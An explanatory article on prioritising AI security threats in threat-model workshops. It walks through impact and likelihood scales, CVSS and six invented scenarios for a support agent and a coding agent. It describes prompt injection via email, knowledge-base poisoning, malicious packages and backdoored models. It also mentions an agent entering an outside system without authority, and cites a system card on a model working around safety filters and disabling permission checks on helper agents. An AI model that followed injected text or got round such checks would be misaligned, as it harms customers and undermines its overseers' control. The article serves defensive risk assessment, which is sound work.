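# Prioritising AI security threat scenarios: criteria, scoring rules and consistent rating in threat-model workshops

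## What a workshop rates, and what a priority rating is for

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how attackers or accidents could harm a system and what its owners should do about it. It was developed for conventional software, and teams now apply it to AI systems too. Much of the work happens in workshops, where the people who build and run a system draw its parts on a whiteboard and go through them one by one. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short text by practitioners, reduces the discussion to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

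The British Government Security Group's guidance, *Performing threat modelling* (last updated in October 2025), gives a fair picture of who attends a workshop. Cyber security specialists lead it, joined by people who know the service's hardware, software, data and architecture. Together they map the components and the trust boundaries between them (the lines where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one), taking a few components per workshop so that each gets enough attention. They then list possible controls with rough cost estimates and pass the result to the managers responsible for the risk. The manifesto takes the broader view that anyone who worries about a system's privacy, safety or security should take part. This has some merit for rating, because a security specialist can judge how hard an attack is, but the head of customer support probably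 has a better idea of how much harm a wrong answer to a customer does.

A threat-model workshop produces a list of threats. Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*, from March 2026, lists 14 threat events for a fictional department that pays out grants, from reused passwords to failing hardware. It gives the weakness behind each event and a remedy, and a separate table estimates the effort needed for 11 controls, from several days to several months. The threat events aren't rated, so a team using the document could see that better logging takes days, but not whether a forged bank account matters more than an overloaded network connection. This is partly because Government Security Group treats threat modelling as the step before a risk assessment. Other guidance expects the ranking sooner. *AI Threats*, a chapter published by No Starch Press, calls for the final report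 to rank threats by severity and probability.

A priority rating is the level a team gives to a scenario, such as critical, high, medium or low. It determines how soon someone must act and who may accept the risk if nobody does.

### Two invented agents and six scenarios

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or a code runner. An invented company runs two of them. Its support agent reads customer email and a knowledge base (the company's own help articles), looks up customer records and issues small refunds. Its coding agent runs code, installs packages (ready-made software, mostly written by strangers) and pushes its changes to the company's source code repository. By the end of a workshop, the company's team has listed six scenarios.

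1. An outsider's email contains instructions to the support agent, which follows them and leaks another customer's record.
2. A user talks the support agent into refunds that the company does not owe.
3. Someone poisons the knowledge base, and for weeks the support agent gives customers false payment details.
4. The coding agent installs a malicious package, which steals the company's signing keys, the secret keys that prove its software is genuine.
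5. The base model that the company downloaded for its coding agent contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted in it, and the agent puts security flaws into code that the company ships.
6. With no attacker involved, the coding agent enters an outside system that it had no authority to touch.

Some of these scenarios would have been familiar to security teams before language models, since a human developer can also install a malicious package. Microsoft's February 2026 post *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* names three features of AI that change threat modelling.

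The first is that the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs, so a team has to consider a range of outcomes. In scenario 2, one refusal is weak evidence of safety, because the user can send the same message again.

Language models also receive instructions and data in one stream. Conventional software treats untrusted input as data, but a model may treat a sentence in a customer's email as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page, as in scenario 1.

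The remaining feature Microsoft identifies is reach through tools and memory. An agent calls other systems and keeps information between tasks, so one failure can spread. For example, if the knowledge base contains one false article about payment, the support agent can repeat the error to every customer who asks how to pay.

### From a flaw to an order of work

People in workshops use half a dozen words for these things almost interchangeably, and the ratings suffer for it.

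A vulnerability is a weakness in the system. In the invented company, for example, the support agent's lookup tool opens any customer's record, regardless of who wrote the email. A threat scenario states who or what causes which harm, to which asset, and by which route. One vulnerability can lead to several scenarios. Government Cyber Unit's example lists the same weakness (poor authentication, weak passwords, stolen credentials) with three different threat events. A team that rates weaknesses would give all three events the same number, even though the harm they cause may differ considerably.

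The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *threat scenario* slightly differently, as a set of threat events with one or more sources, "partially ordered in time", meaning that some events must come before others. Scenario 4 fits well because the package must arrive before it can run, and run before it can reach the keys. The definition helps a workshop find where a defender could break the chain of events, but it leaves out the harm, which the workshop needs to know to rate impact.

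Severity is how bad a weakness is, regardless of the circumstances of the organisation that has it. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes risk as typically a function of the degree of harm and the likelihood that it will occur. The priority rating is a decision based on the risk, and organisations differ in how they make it. Microsoft, for example, sets priority by impact and uses likelihood only to choose the response.

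The order of work is different from the priority of threats because it also depends on how long the fixes take. Two of the controls in Government Cyber Unit's example would make it harder to divert a grant to a false bank account. Matching account details against the organisation that won the grant takes several months. Making users request a change of bank details through a manual check takes several days. A sensible team would start with the manual check, but this would not change the threat's priority.

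The invented company faces the same situation when it compares scenarios. Suppose that it rates the backdoored model (scenario 5) high and the undue refunds (scenario 2) medium. Lowering the refund limit takes an afternoon, while finding a backdoor in a model may take months with no guarantee of success, so the refund fix can go first. But the team should not lower scenario 5 to medium because the remedy takes so much work. The manager with the authority to accept a high risk would then never hear about it. The effort required is a good reason to delay the fix, but it would be hidden in a rating that is supposed to describe the risk.

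### Severity scores and their limits

Security teams already rate the severity of software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used score from 0 to 10 that the non-profit FIRST maintains. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) builds the score from three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much a successful attack would damage the system's data. Threat metrics reflect whether attackers have working methods for exploiting the flaw, and Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation's systems and defences. If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental metrics, the calculation uses the worst case for both.

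Most published scores are of this incomplete kind. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that it supplies only Base metrics. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NVD scores it 10.0. That score is defensible as a cautious statement about severity but would be absurd as an estimate of risk, since the people assigning it know almost nothing about the flaw.

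FIRST warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that Base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". It considers a score that includes the Threat and Environmental metrics much closer to a measure of risk. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier critics who say companies often ignore this warning. People also apply CVSS inconsistently when rating severity. In the same study, 68% of the 59 people who rated the same flaws twice changed a severity level.

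CVSS also misses some of the risk from AI agents. FIRST places the number of customers affected, the money lost and any threat to life outside the scope of CVSS, and in scenario 3 the lost money is most of the harm. Scenario 6 may involve no flaw in the company's software, because every tool worked as its makers intended and the agent used them to go somewhere it should not have. A team that starts from CVSS scores can rate the flaws in its software and still have no rating for scenario 6.

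### Wording a scenario so that people can rate it

Suppose someone in the invented workshop writes "prompt injection" on a sticky note and asks how likely it is. One person imagines a rude reply to a customer, another imagines a leaked record, and a third imagines stolen signing keys. Their ratings can differ because they are rating different events. Prompt injection is a technique, so the group has to rewrite the note as a sentence that says what someone does with it.

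The team begins with the actor, an outsider who has no account with the company. The route is an email to the support address. The asset is other customers' records, and the harm is that the outsider receives one. Two more details settle what the numbers will refer to: the period, and the controls that the team assumes are running. The result is longer than a sticky note allows:

> Within the next twelve months, an outsider with no account emails instructions to the support address, and the support agent follows them, looks up another customer's record and sends that customer's name, address and order history to the outsider. This scenario assumes today's controls, which block card numbers in outgoing email but do not limit whose record the agent can open.

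The participants now have something specific to disagree about. If one of them thinks the filter would catch the reply, the others can point to what the filter blocks.

Each part of the sentence prevents a particular misunderstanding. The first is headed "Actor or cause" because some scenarios have no attacker. NIST's definition of a *threat source* covers both deliberate attacks and situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability, so scenario 6 belongs on the list. The team can write its cause as "while trying to finish an ordinary task, the coding agent uses credentials it has come across."

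Databases and passwords are the obvious assets, but Microsoft also includes users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions, and argues that teams tend to under-protect such abstract assets. In scenario 3, the assets harmed are the customers' money and their reasonable trust in the support desk's payment instructions, although no data leaves the company.

Workshops need to limit how far they trace a scenario's harm, because otherwise every scenario could end in bankruptcy. Under FIRST's rule for CVSS, which also works here, analysts should limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. For scenario 1, one leaked record is such an outcome. If the team believes that the same email could extract the whole customer database, it should rate that harm as a separate scenario.

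But a workshop can split scenarios too finely. If it wrote a separate scenario for each of ten ways to phrase the malicious email, each would look improbable, though all ten end with the same leaked record. It seems best to split scenarios where the harm or the remedy differs and to keep variations of the same attack together.

A likelihood means little without a stated period, because almost any scenario is likely over a long enough one. The team should also write down the date. NIST points out that systems, threats and environments change, so any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time.

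### With or without the controls

The line about controls determines which of two risks the team is rating. Inherent risk is the risk without controls, and residual risk is what remains with the current controls in place. If the invented company caps each refund and requires a member of staff to approve anything above the cap, the inherent risk of scenario 2 is that a persuasive user obtains refunds of any size, while the residual risk is a series of small refunds. If only half the room has the cap in mind, the two halves will give different ratings even though they agree about every fact.

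Residual risk is the better basis for priority because it describes the company's current situation. Only controls that are running today should count as present. Counting a filter planned for next quarter would lower the priority of the work needed to install it. The inherent rating is still worth noting when one control provides most of the risk reduction, because it indicates how high the risk would be if that control failed.

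CVSS Base scores are hard to compare with residual ratings, which account for existing controls. FIRST counts an organisation's own firewall filters and access lists only in the Environmental metrics, so a Base score copied from a public database does not reflect them.

Microsoft describes residual risk in AI systems as an expected property of varying output rather than an engineering failure, which seems right. But it overstates the contrast with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that teams can remove risks completely. In its guide for conventional information systems, NIST already advises organisations to choose responses that fit their risk tolerance, which they would have little need to do if they could always eliminate the risk.

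### What the numbers on a scale mean

Most teams rate on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers give an order but not distances. If the invented team gives the leaked record an impact of 2 and the stolen signing keys a 4, it has rated the theft of the keys as worse, but not as twice as bad or as equal to any particular number of leaked records.

A CVSS score also began as an ordering, although its decimal point makes it look more precise. For version 4.0, FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets. Experts compared pairs of sets and judged which was more severe. The group then fed these judgements into the Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players from match results. A wide gap between two sets in the resulting ranking means that experts would very probably agree on which is worse, not that one does many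 times the damage of the other.

Five members of the group then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical severity, and the group averaged their marks. It then fitted the sets in each band to the scores available there. The critical band, from 9.0 to 10.0, has 11 possible scores, and the medium band, from 4.0 to 6.9, has 30. FIRST kept these ranges from the previous version so that the new scores would line up with the old ones. A flaw that scores 9.0 is therefore more severe, in these experts' judgement, than one that scores 4.5, but the ratio between the scores doesn't measure how the damage compares.

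An ordinal rating is enough to sort a list or find a group's median rating. Averaging two ratings, or multiplying an impact by a likelihood, requires a further assumption about the distances between the levels, even if nobody in the workshop states it.

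## Impact: how bad it would be

Impact is how bad the harm would be if the attack or accident succeeded. An objection such as "it would never get past the filter" is therefore about likelihood and doesn't belong in this rating. Impact also depends on who uses the software and for what, which a code repository does not show. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) works out how feasible an attack is from evidence in the repository, but requires the system's stakeholders to supply the impact. For that reason, its experiments on public open-source projects give every attack the same impact.

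### Which outcome, whose harm, and when

Two people can agree about everything that would happen in a scenario and still rate its impact differently, because they count different things.

Raters can score impact by the typical outcome or the worst credible one. The worst credible outcome is better, since a language model's behaviour varies and the rare bad result is often why the scenario is on the list. In scenario 2, a user typically talks the support agent into a single refund of, say, $50. In a bad month, users might do this 200 times before anyone checks the accounts, which would cost $10,000.

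To decide what is credible, the team can use the rule about reasonable final outcomes, which FIRST illustrates with two examples. In one, a web server reveals the administrator's password to a remote attacker. FIRST counts only the loss of secrecy, because nobody knows whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. In the other, someone who already has an account on the machine obtains the same password. FIRST counts full control, because that person can log back in as the administrator. A workshop can apply the same test by asking participants to name each step between the attack and the harm.

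The team must rate likelihood for the same outcome it rates for impact. If it combines the impact of 200 refunds with the likelihood of a single refund, it will overstate the risk.

The team also has to decide whose harm counts. In Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, the top-level entry for people is the loss of key leaders and critical staff, which is harm to the college. eLandings' *Categories of Harm and Impact Definitions*, from a reporting system for Alaska's commercial fisheries, counts distress and financial loss to "any party". The wider definition seems right for AI agents. In scenario 3, customers send their money to a thief, and if the company refuses to compensate them, a scale that counts only the company's losses would make the theft look minor. A scale that also counted harm to customers and employees would still miss the victim in scenario 6,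 an outsider who may never have heard of the company.

The remaining choice is whether to rate harm before or after recovery. eLandings counts only unrecoverable financial loss. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how well agents recognise risk, distinguishes restoring data from undoing real-world consequences. A company can restore a deleted customer record from a backup, but it can't retrieve one it emailed to a stranger. The invented team therefore rates the harm that remains after recovery, plus the cost of recovering and any harm done in the meantime. It assumes the company can use only recovery methods it has already tested.

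### Kinds of harm, and how to combine them

Security teams traditionally divide harm into losses of confidentiality (someone sees what they should not), integrity (someone changes what they should not) and availability (the system stops working). If an attacker deletes every page on a website, FIRST counts that as a loss of integrity, not availability, because the web server is still running.

These categories describe what happens to data and systems. A workshop also needs to consider safety, money, legal duties and trust. The CVSS Base score does not cover safety, but an organisation can record a predictable injury in its Environmental metrics if the injury would be major or worse.

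Adding up the ratings for different kinds of harm gives strange results on an ordinal scale. With seven kinds of harm, a scenario rated 2 (minor) on all of them totals 14. It would outrank a scenario that causes a death, rated 5 on safety and 1 on everything else, which totals 11.

Adding also counts the same loss repeatedly. A leaked record is a loss of confidentiality that may lead to a fine, which costs money, and to bad publicity, which costs trust. The previous version of CVSS softened this problem with a formula that Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* reproduces:

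$$\text{Impact} = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

C, I and A are the values given to losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each further loss adds less. If each loss has a value of 0.5, one gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. Version 4.0 instead sorts flaws into groups by impact. For impact on the flawed system itself, the worst group requires high losses of both confidentiality and integrity, while a single high loss of any kind puts the flaw in the middle group.

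For a workshop, taking the highest rating is simpler and easier to explain, but it gives a scenario with five kinds of moderate harm the same 3 as a scenario with only one. The invented team avoids most of this problem by adding up financial losses before it rates anything. Fines, repairs, compensation and lost sales can all be measured in dollars, which can be added, unlike ordinal ratings. A legal duty to report an incident may apply however small the loss, so the team notes it beside the rating.

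### A five-level scale

The anchors below are for the invented company, which could not survive losing much more than $5 million. A scenario's impact level is the worst level it reaches in any column.

| Level | Total cost to everyone affected | People outside the company | What remains after recovery, apart from cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $1,000 | Nobody notices | Nothing; staff undo the damage within an hour |
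| 2 Minor | $1,000 to $20,000 | Some lose time, but no money or privacy | Nothing, though repairs take days |
| 3 Moderate | Over $20,000, up to $250,000 | Up to 100 lose money or privacy | Harm to a few people that nobody can undo, such as an address in a stranger's hands |
| 4 Major | Over $250,000, up to $5 million | More than 100 lose money or privacy, or someone suffers serious injury or financial ruin | Lasting harm to many customers or to another organisation |
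| 5 Severe | Over $5 million | More than 10,000 lose money or privacy, or someone dies | Continuing harm that the company cannot trace or stop |

Another organisation should keep the structure and change the amounts. Fleming College's most severe financial level starts at $3.5 million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts about risks to society, uses level 5 only for catastrophes such as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The invented company could lose everything it owns and still fall far short of level 5. That scale suits the survey, but in the company's workshop it would put all six scenarios close together at the bottom.

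### The same leak on two published scales

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, an established checklist of six types of threat, to AI systems. It rates impact from 1 to 5 but describes only the ends of the scale. Level 1 is a negligible loss of quality, and level 5 is a catastrophe "such as PII [personally identifiable information] leakage or full safety bypass".

Read literally, this gives scenario 1 a 5, because a customer's name and address are personal information, and a leak of the entire customer database would get the same score. The stolen signing keys in scenario 4 are neither personal information nor a bypass of the model's safety training, so raters would have to decide for themselves how to score them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scoring relies heavily on the analyst's judgement.

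In their case study, they attacked a test chatbot that read customer emails, and in one attack the chatbot obeyed an email and printed its user database. After new defences cut the overall success rate of their attacks from 80% to 15%, they rightly kept the impact score at 5, because a successful attack would still do as much harm. A cap on refunds, by contrast, would lower the impact of scenario 2.

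CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft decision table for AI agents from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. One of its inputs, Systemic Impact, has three levels:

- *Contained* harm stays within the agent itself, a single user's data or a non-critical system, with negligible effect on the business.
- *Significant* harm affects a major business function or a critical internal system, or causes failures that spread within a business unit.
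- *Critical* harm threatens the survival of the whole organisation, public safety or critical infrastructure.

On this scale, the leaked record in scenario 1 is "contained", the lowest level, because it is a single user's data. The same event is at the top of the other published scale. The invented team's score of 3 falls between the two, which is probably fair to the customer, because a stranger now has their address.

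CERT/CC joins the harms within each level with "or", so any one of them is enough, just as the highest rating decides in the invented team's scale. It describes all three levels, which helps raters, but the descriptions mostly concern the organisation that runs the agent. In scenario 6, an outsider's server might count as a non-critical system, but the legal consequences of breaking into it would hardly be negligible for the business.

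### Harm beyond the flawed system

CVSS version 4.0 rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, which are harmed as a result. The previous version had a single setting, called Scope, for whether the harm extended beyond the vulnerable system. According to SecurityWeek, FIRST said the new version removes ambiguity in scoring harm to subsequent systems.

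For example, a program running in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) might exploit a flaw to delete files on the real computer. The virtual machine is the vulnerable system and the real computer is a subsequent system. Rating them separately lets raters record that the flaw does little damage to the virtual machine but a great deal to the real computer.

This is common with AI agents because they are built to act on other systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, compares the same database flaw in a passive reporting tool and in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. In scenario 4, almost all of the harm is to the customers who trust software signed with the stolen keys, while the malicious package may do no lasting damage to the coding agent.

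But the boundary is not always obvious. FIRST defines a system by its coherent function and security policies, and treats a database that serves only a smart speaker as part of the speaker. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a discussion on the forum of the wiki program XWiki, the writer had treated access to files elsewhere on the server as harm outside XWiki under CVSS version 3. But one of FIRST's examples for version 4.0 appears to treat the whole web server as one system, which would leave no subsequent system to rate.

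A workshop can avoid most of this argument by listing the harm to the agent and the harm to everything else, then rating the worse of the two, so that moving an item across the boundary doesn't change the rating. Exaggeration is a more serious danger. OWASP recommends judging subsequent harm by the full range of systems that a compromised agent can reach. The coding agent can reach the internet, so a team that applied this carelessly would give all the agent's scenarios a 5. The team should count harm to a system only if it can explain how the scenario being rated would cause that harm.

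### Hard cases for the scale

Suppose 300 customers each lose $40 in one scenario, and a single customer loses $12,000 in another. The total is the same, but on the invented scale the first scores 4 because of the number of people affected, and the second scores 3. The second may be worse if $12,000 was all the customer had, so level 4 also covers the financial ruin of one person. eLandings similarly reserves its highest level for distress that is particularly severe or affects many people.

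Small harms can add up when an attack is repeated. FIRST gives the example of an attack that leaks only a little of a computer's memory each time but eventually brings down the service. It rates the loss of availability as high because the attacker can keep repeating the attack. The same reasoning applies to the 200 refunds.

A reversible action can be worse than an irreversible one. On the invented scale, an outage that costs $100,000 in lost sales and ends with everything restored is a 3, while the permanent deletion of a log file that nobody needs is a 1. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, comes close to rating every irreversible action above every reversible one. On its scale, 50 means mild, reversible disruption and 100 means significant harm that is difficult to reverse, and the outage fits neither description.

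Irreversibility still deserves some extra weight because the team's estimates may be wrong, and the company can't undo an irreversible action that proves worse than expected. When the team can't decide between two levels for an irreversible harm, it therefore chooses the higher one.

Reversibility also depends on preparation. OWASP describes an agent that misinterprets an instruction to clear a cache (temporary files) and deletes the computer's root directory, which contains everything. This could end a business that has no tested backup, while one that has a backup might lose a few days' work.

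Loss of trust is the hardest harm to anchor because it has no natural unit. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* places "systemic loss of trust" at its highest level, while CERT/CC lists reputational damage under its middle one. Microsoft argues that failures involving abstract assets such as trust cause the most lasting damage. This is plausible, but it also makes it easy to push any scenario up to 5 by saying "customers would lose trust in us". The invented team therefore asks who would stop trusting what, and what they would then do. It puts lost sales in the cost column if customers would leave, and uses the last column if they would stop believing genuine payment instructions.

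### Impact ratings for the six scenarios

The invented team rates the worst credible outcome for everyone affected, with today's controls in place.

1. **Leaked customer record: 3.** One customer loses privacy, and the company cannot get the record back from the outsider. The investigation would probably cost less than $20,000, so the loss of privacy decides the rating.
2. **Undue refunds: 2.** With the refund cap in place, 200 refunds of $50 would cost the company $10,000. No customer loses anything.
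3. **Poisoned knowledge base: 4.** The team thinks 300 customers could each send $400 to the thief before anyone noticed. The total of $120,000 is only moderate, but more than 100 people lose money, and many may no longer trust payment instructions from the support desk.
4. **Stolen signing keys: 5.** The thief can distribute malicious software that customers' computers accept as genuine. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a severity scale for the actions of AI agents, treats giving another party standing access as an aggravating factor, and these keys provide something similar. The company can cancel them, but it can't find every copy of the software already signed with them.
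5. **Backdoored model: 5.** The security flaws are in products that customers already use, and each may look like an ordinary programming mistake. The company cannot say which parts of its code are safe, so it can neither trace the harm nor be sure of stopping it.
6. **Unauthorised entry into an outside system: 4.** The agent could expose or damage another organisation's data, and the company has no power to repair a system that it doesn't own. The team stops short of 5 because it can shut down the agent and use its logs to tell the victim what happened. If those logs proved incomplete, the case for a 5 would be much stronger.

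## Likelihood: how probable, over what period

Likelihood is the chance that a scenario happens at least once in a stated period. The team can't judge whether a percentage is high or low until it agrees on the unit, such as per email or per year. Suppose a member of the invented team says that scenario 1, the leaked customer record, is "about 1% likely". If that means 1% of all emails cause a leak, the support agent, which answers 240,000 emails a year, would leak 2,400 records a year. If it means 1% of malicious emails cause a leak, and outsiders send 50 of them a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. If it means 1% a year, the company could expect one leak a century.

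### From one attempt to a year

A simple formula converts the chance per attempt into the chance over a year. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and there are n attempts, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. With a 2% success rate and 50 attempts, the chance that all fail is about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

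The formula also applies when nobody is attacking. If the support agent pastes one customer's details into a reply to another once in a million emails, the chance of at least one such mistake in 240,000 emails is about 21%. Microsoft notes that a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. In the invented company, it would occur about once in four years. The same model can therefore need a different likelihood rating in a company that uses it far more.

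Developers sometimes publish rates in units that are harder to convert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found them in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need many for one task. At a rate just below 0.01%, a company whose agents produced a million completions a year would have nearly 100 such events.

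The team in this invented example rates every scenario over twelve months. A longer period would raise every probability. For example, a 10% chance each year comes to 41% over five years. The team uses twelve months even for a three-month pilot, because companies often extend pilots and because a shorter period would make the pilot look safer than a permanent system with the same weaknesses.

### When attempts are not independent

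The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the others. Fifty malicious emails to one support agent probably break this assumption, because they all test the same defences.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has a weakness that lets each malicious email succeed 10% of the time, and an 80% chance that it has no weakness. The average success rate is still 2%. But the chance of at least one leak from 50 emails is now about 20% rather than 64%, because there is an 80% chance that no email will succeed, however many the attackers send during the year.

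In tests, attackers are more likely to succeed when they can make more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan for a model released in 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. Assuming that each attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

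The system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) that Anthropic released for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 contains a more striking example. An automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its windows and buttons. With no added safeguards and the model's extended thinking switched on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All of the successes, about 15, came in a single scenario. If they had been independent, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one.

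An average rate can therefore be a poor guide to a particular system. A team that sees only the 0.54% average can't tell whether its own agent's situation resembles the one vulnerable scenario or the 13 that resisted attack.

Attackers who learn from their failures cause the opposite error. If the fortieth email is better than the first, a yearly figure based on the success rate of first attempts will be too low. One success also makes others more likely, since the attacker can reuse or sell the wording that worked.

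Scenario 5, the backdoored model, is an extreme case because the company has already downloaded the model, which either contains a backdoor or doesn't. Running the model 10,000 times may give a backdoor more chances to do harm, but doesn't make it more likely that somebody planted one.

### What published scales measure

Many published scales have an input for likelihood, or something close to it, that measures neither a probability nor a period.

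In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score how easy an attack is, from 1 for attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools to 5 for attacks that almost anyone can carry out with automated tools. Ease is useful evidence of likelihood, because more people can attempt an easy attack. But likelihood also depends on what attackers gain, so an easy attack with no reward may be rare, and a large enough reward may make a difficult one likely. The scale also has no obvious place for scenario 6, which has no attacker.

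After adding defences to their test chatbot, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2. Lowering the rating was reasonable, but the scale defines likelihood only by resources, skill and tools, while the defences changed how often attacks worked. A 2 also sounds reassuring for an attack that still succeeds 15% of the time. Twenty independent attempts at that rate would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

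Other scales count past incidents. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, into 29 groups and ranks the groups by number of incidents. A group in the top quarter gets a likelihood of 5, while rare or emerging risks may get a 1 or 2. Prompt injection has 42 incidents, the third-highest count, so it gets a 5. Attacks through the supply chain or tampered pretrained models share a group with 15 incidents, below the middle of the ranking. Scenarios 4 and 5 would probably both belong in that group and get the same likelihood, although malicious packages and backdoored models reach a company in different ways.

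A rank also doesn't measure how often incidents happen. If every kind of incident became twice as common next year, the ranks and the ratings would stay the same. The counts leave out systems that ran without trouble, so a widely used kind of system can look dangerous simply because more of them are in use.

Reporting bias makes this worse. A customer insulted by a chatbot can post a screenshot, but a company whose agent leaks a record may not disclose it, and when a backdoor works as intended, nobody knows to report it. The largest group in CORTEX, with 66 incidents, is toxic or misleading output, which is also one of the easiest failures for the public to see. Muhammad and colleagues use two other trackers to reduce the bias of a single database, but an unnoticed leak would be missing from all three.

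The remaining approach is to check whether anyone is exploiting a weakness now. CERT/CC's decision table has three levels: no evidence of exploitation and no public method, a public method, and active exploitation supported by credible public reports. OWASP makes similar distinctions by applying a multiplier to the part of its score that reflects what the agent can do. The multiplier is 1.00 for a weakness under attack, 0.97 where working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 where neither is known.

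OWASP sets the multiplier to 0.97 by default. It argues that many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, without programming, and that attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. This is a good argument against waiting for proof of real attacks. But most weaknesses in agents will then get 0.97 or 1.00, so the multiplier will do little to distinguish them. CERT/CC's scale has a similar problem with prompt injection, because any "well-known method of exploitation" counts as public, and this probably covers nearly every agent that reads email from strangers.

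Both scales describe attacks anywhere in the world, which makes sense for tracking a software flaw that thousands of companies share. The hypothetical team needs to estimate the chance that its own agent will leak a record this year, which also depends on who writes to the company and how much of its systems an outsider can reach.

### A scale with numbers beside the words

The invented team's scale gives each level a probability.

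| Level | Chance of happening at least once in twelve months | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Rare | Under 1% | Less than once in 100 years |
| 2 Unlikely | 1% to 10% | Once in 10 to 100 years |
| 3 Possible | Over 10%, up to 50% | Once in 1.5 to 10 years |
| 4 Likely | Over 50%, up to 90% | Between once in 1.5 years and twice a year |
| 5 Almost certain | Over 90% | More than twice a year |

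The likelihood levels need numbers as well as words. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues studied how people interpret the probability words in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "unlikely" as a chance below about one in three. Readers differed widely, and many chose numbers outside the official ranges even when they had the definitions. They came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the range beside the word. A workshop participant used to the climate reports could reasonably call a 30% chance "unlikely" and choose level 2, although the numbers in the table put it at level 3.

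Three events a year and 300 a year both get the top likelihood level. If the number of events matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome, as with the 200 undue refunds in a bad month.

### Turning test results into a rating

A team can measure the success rate by attacking its own system. The invented team in the earlier example got its 2% by sending 200 malicious emails to a copy of the support agent that held fake customer records, and four succeeded. With so few successes, the usual 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.8% to 5%. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak would be between about 33% and 92%.

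More tests would narrow that range but would not improve the estimate of how many malicious emails to expect. The team got its figure of 50 by searching last year's mail, and the search found only the attempts that somebody could recognise.

Published results can help a team that has no tests of its own if they come from a similar setting. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A result for a coding agent is therefore weak evidence about a support agent that reads email, even if both use the same model.

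The measured success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. For the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a benchmark that Gray Swan had built with government institutes and other developers. It contains 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. These rates apply once a capable attacker has decided to try, so they can replace p in the formula but don't help estimate n. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and reached the others through public services that may have had some.

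Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may not be zero. If n independent trials produce no successes, a true rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model used a web browser. If those scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

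The same rule applies to a company's own history. A company that has had no incidents in three years could still have an average rate of one a year, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one in the next twelve months. "It has never happened to us" is therefore a poor reason for a rating of 1, especially for a recently installed agent.

### Ten runs out of 122

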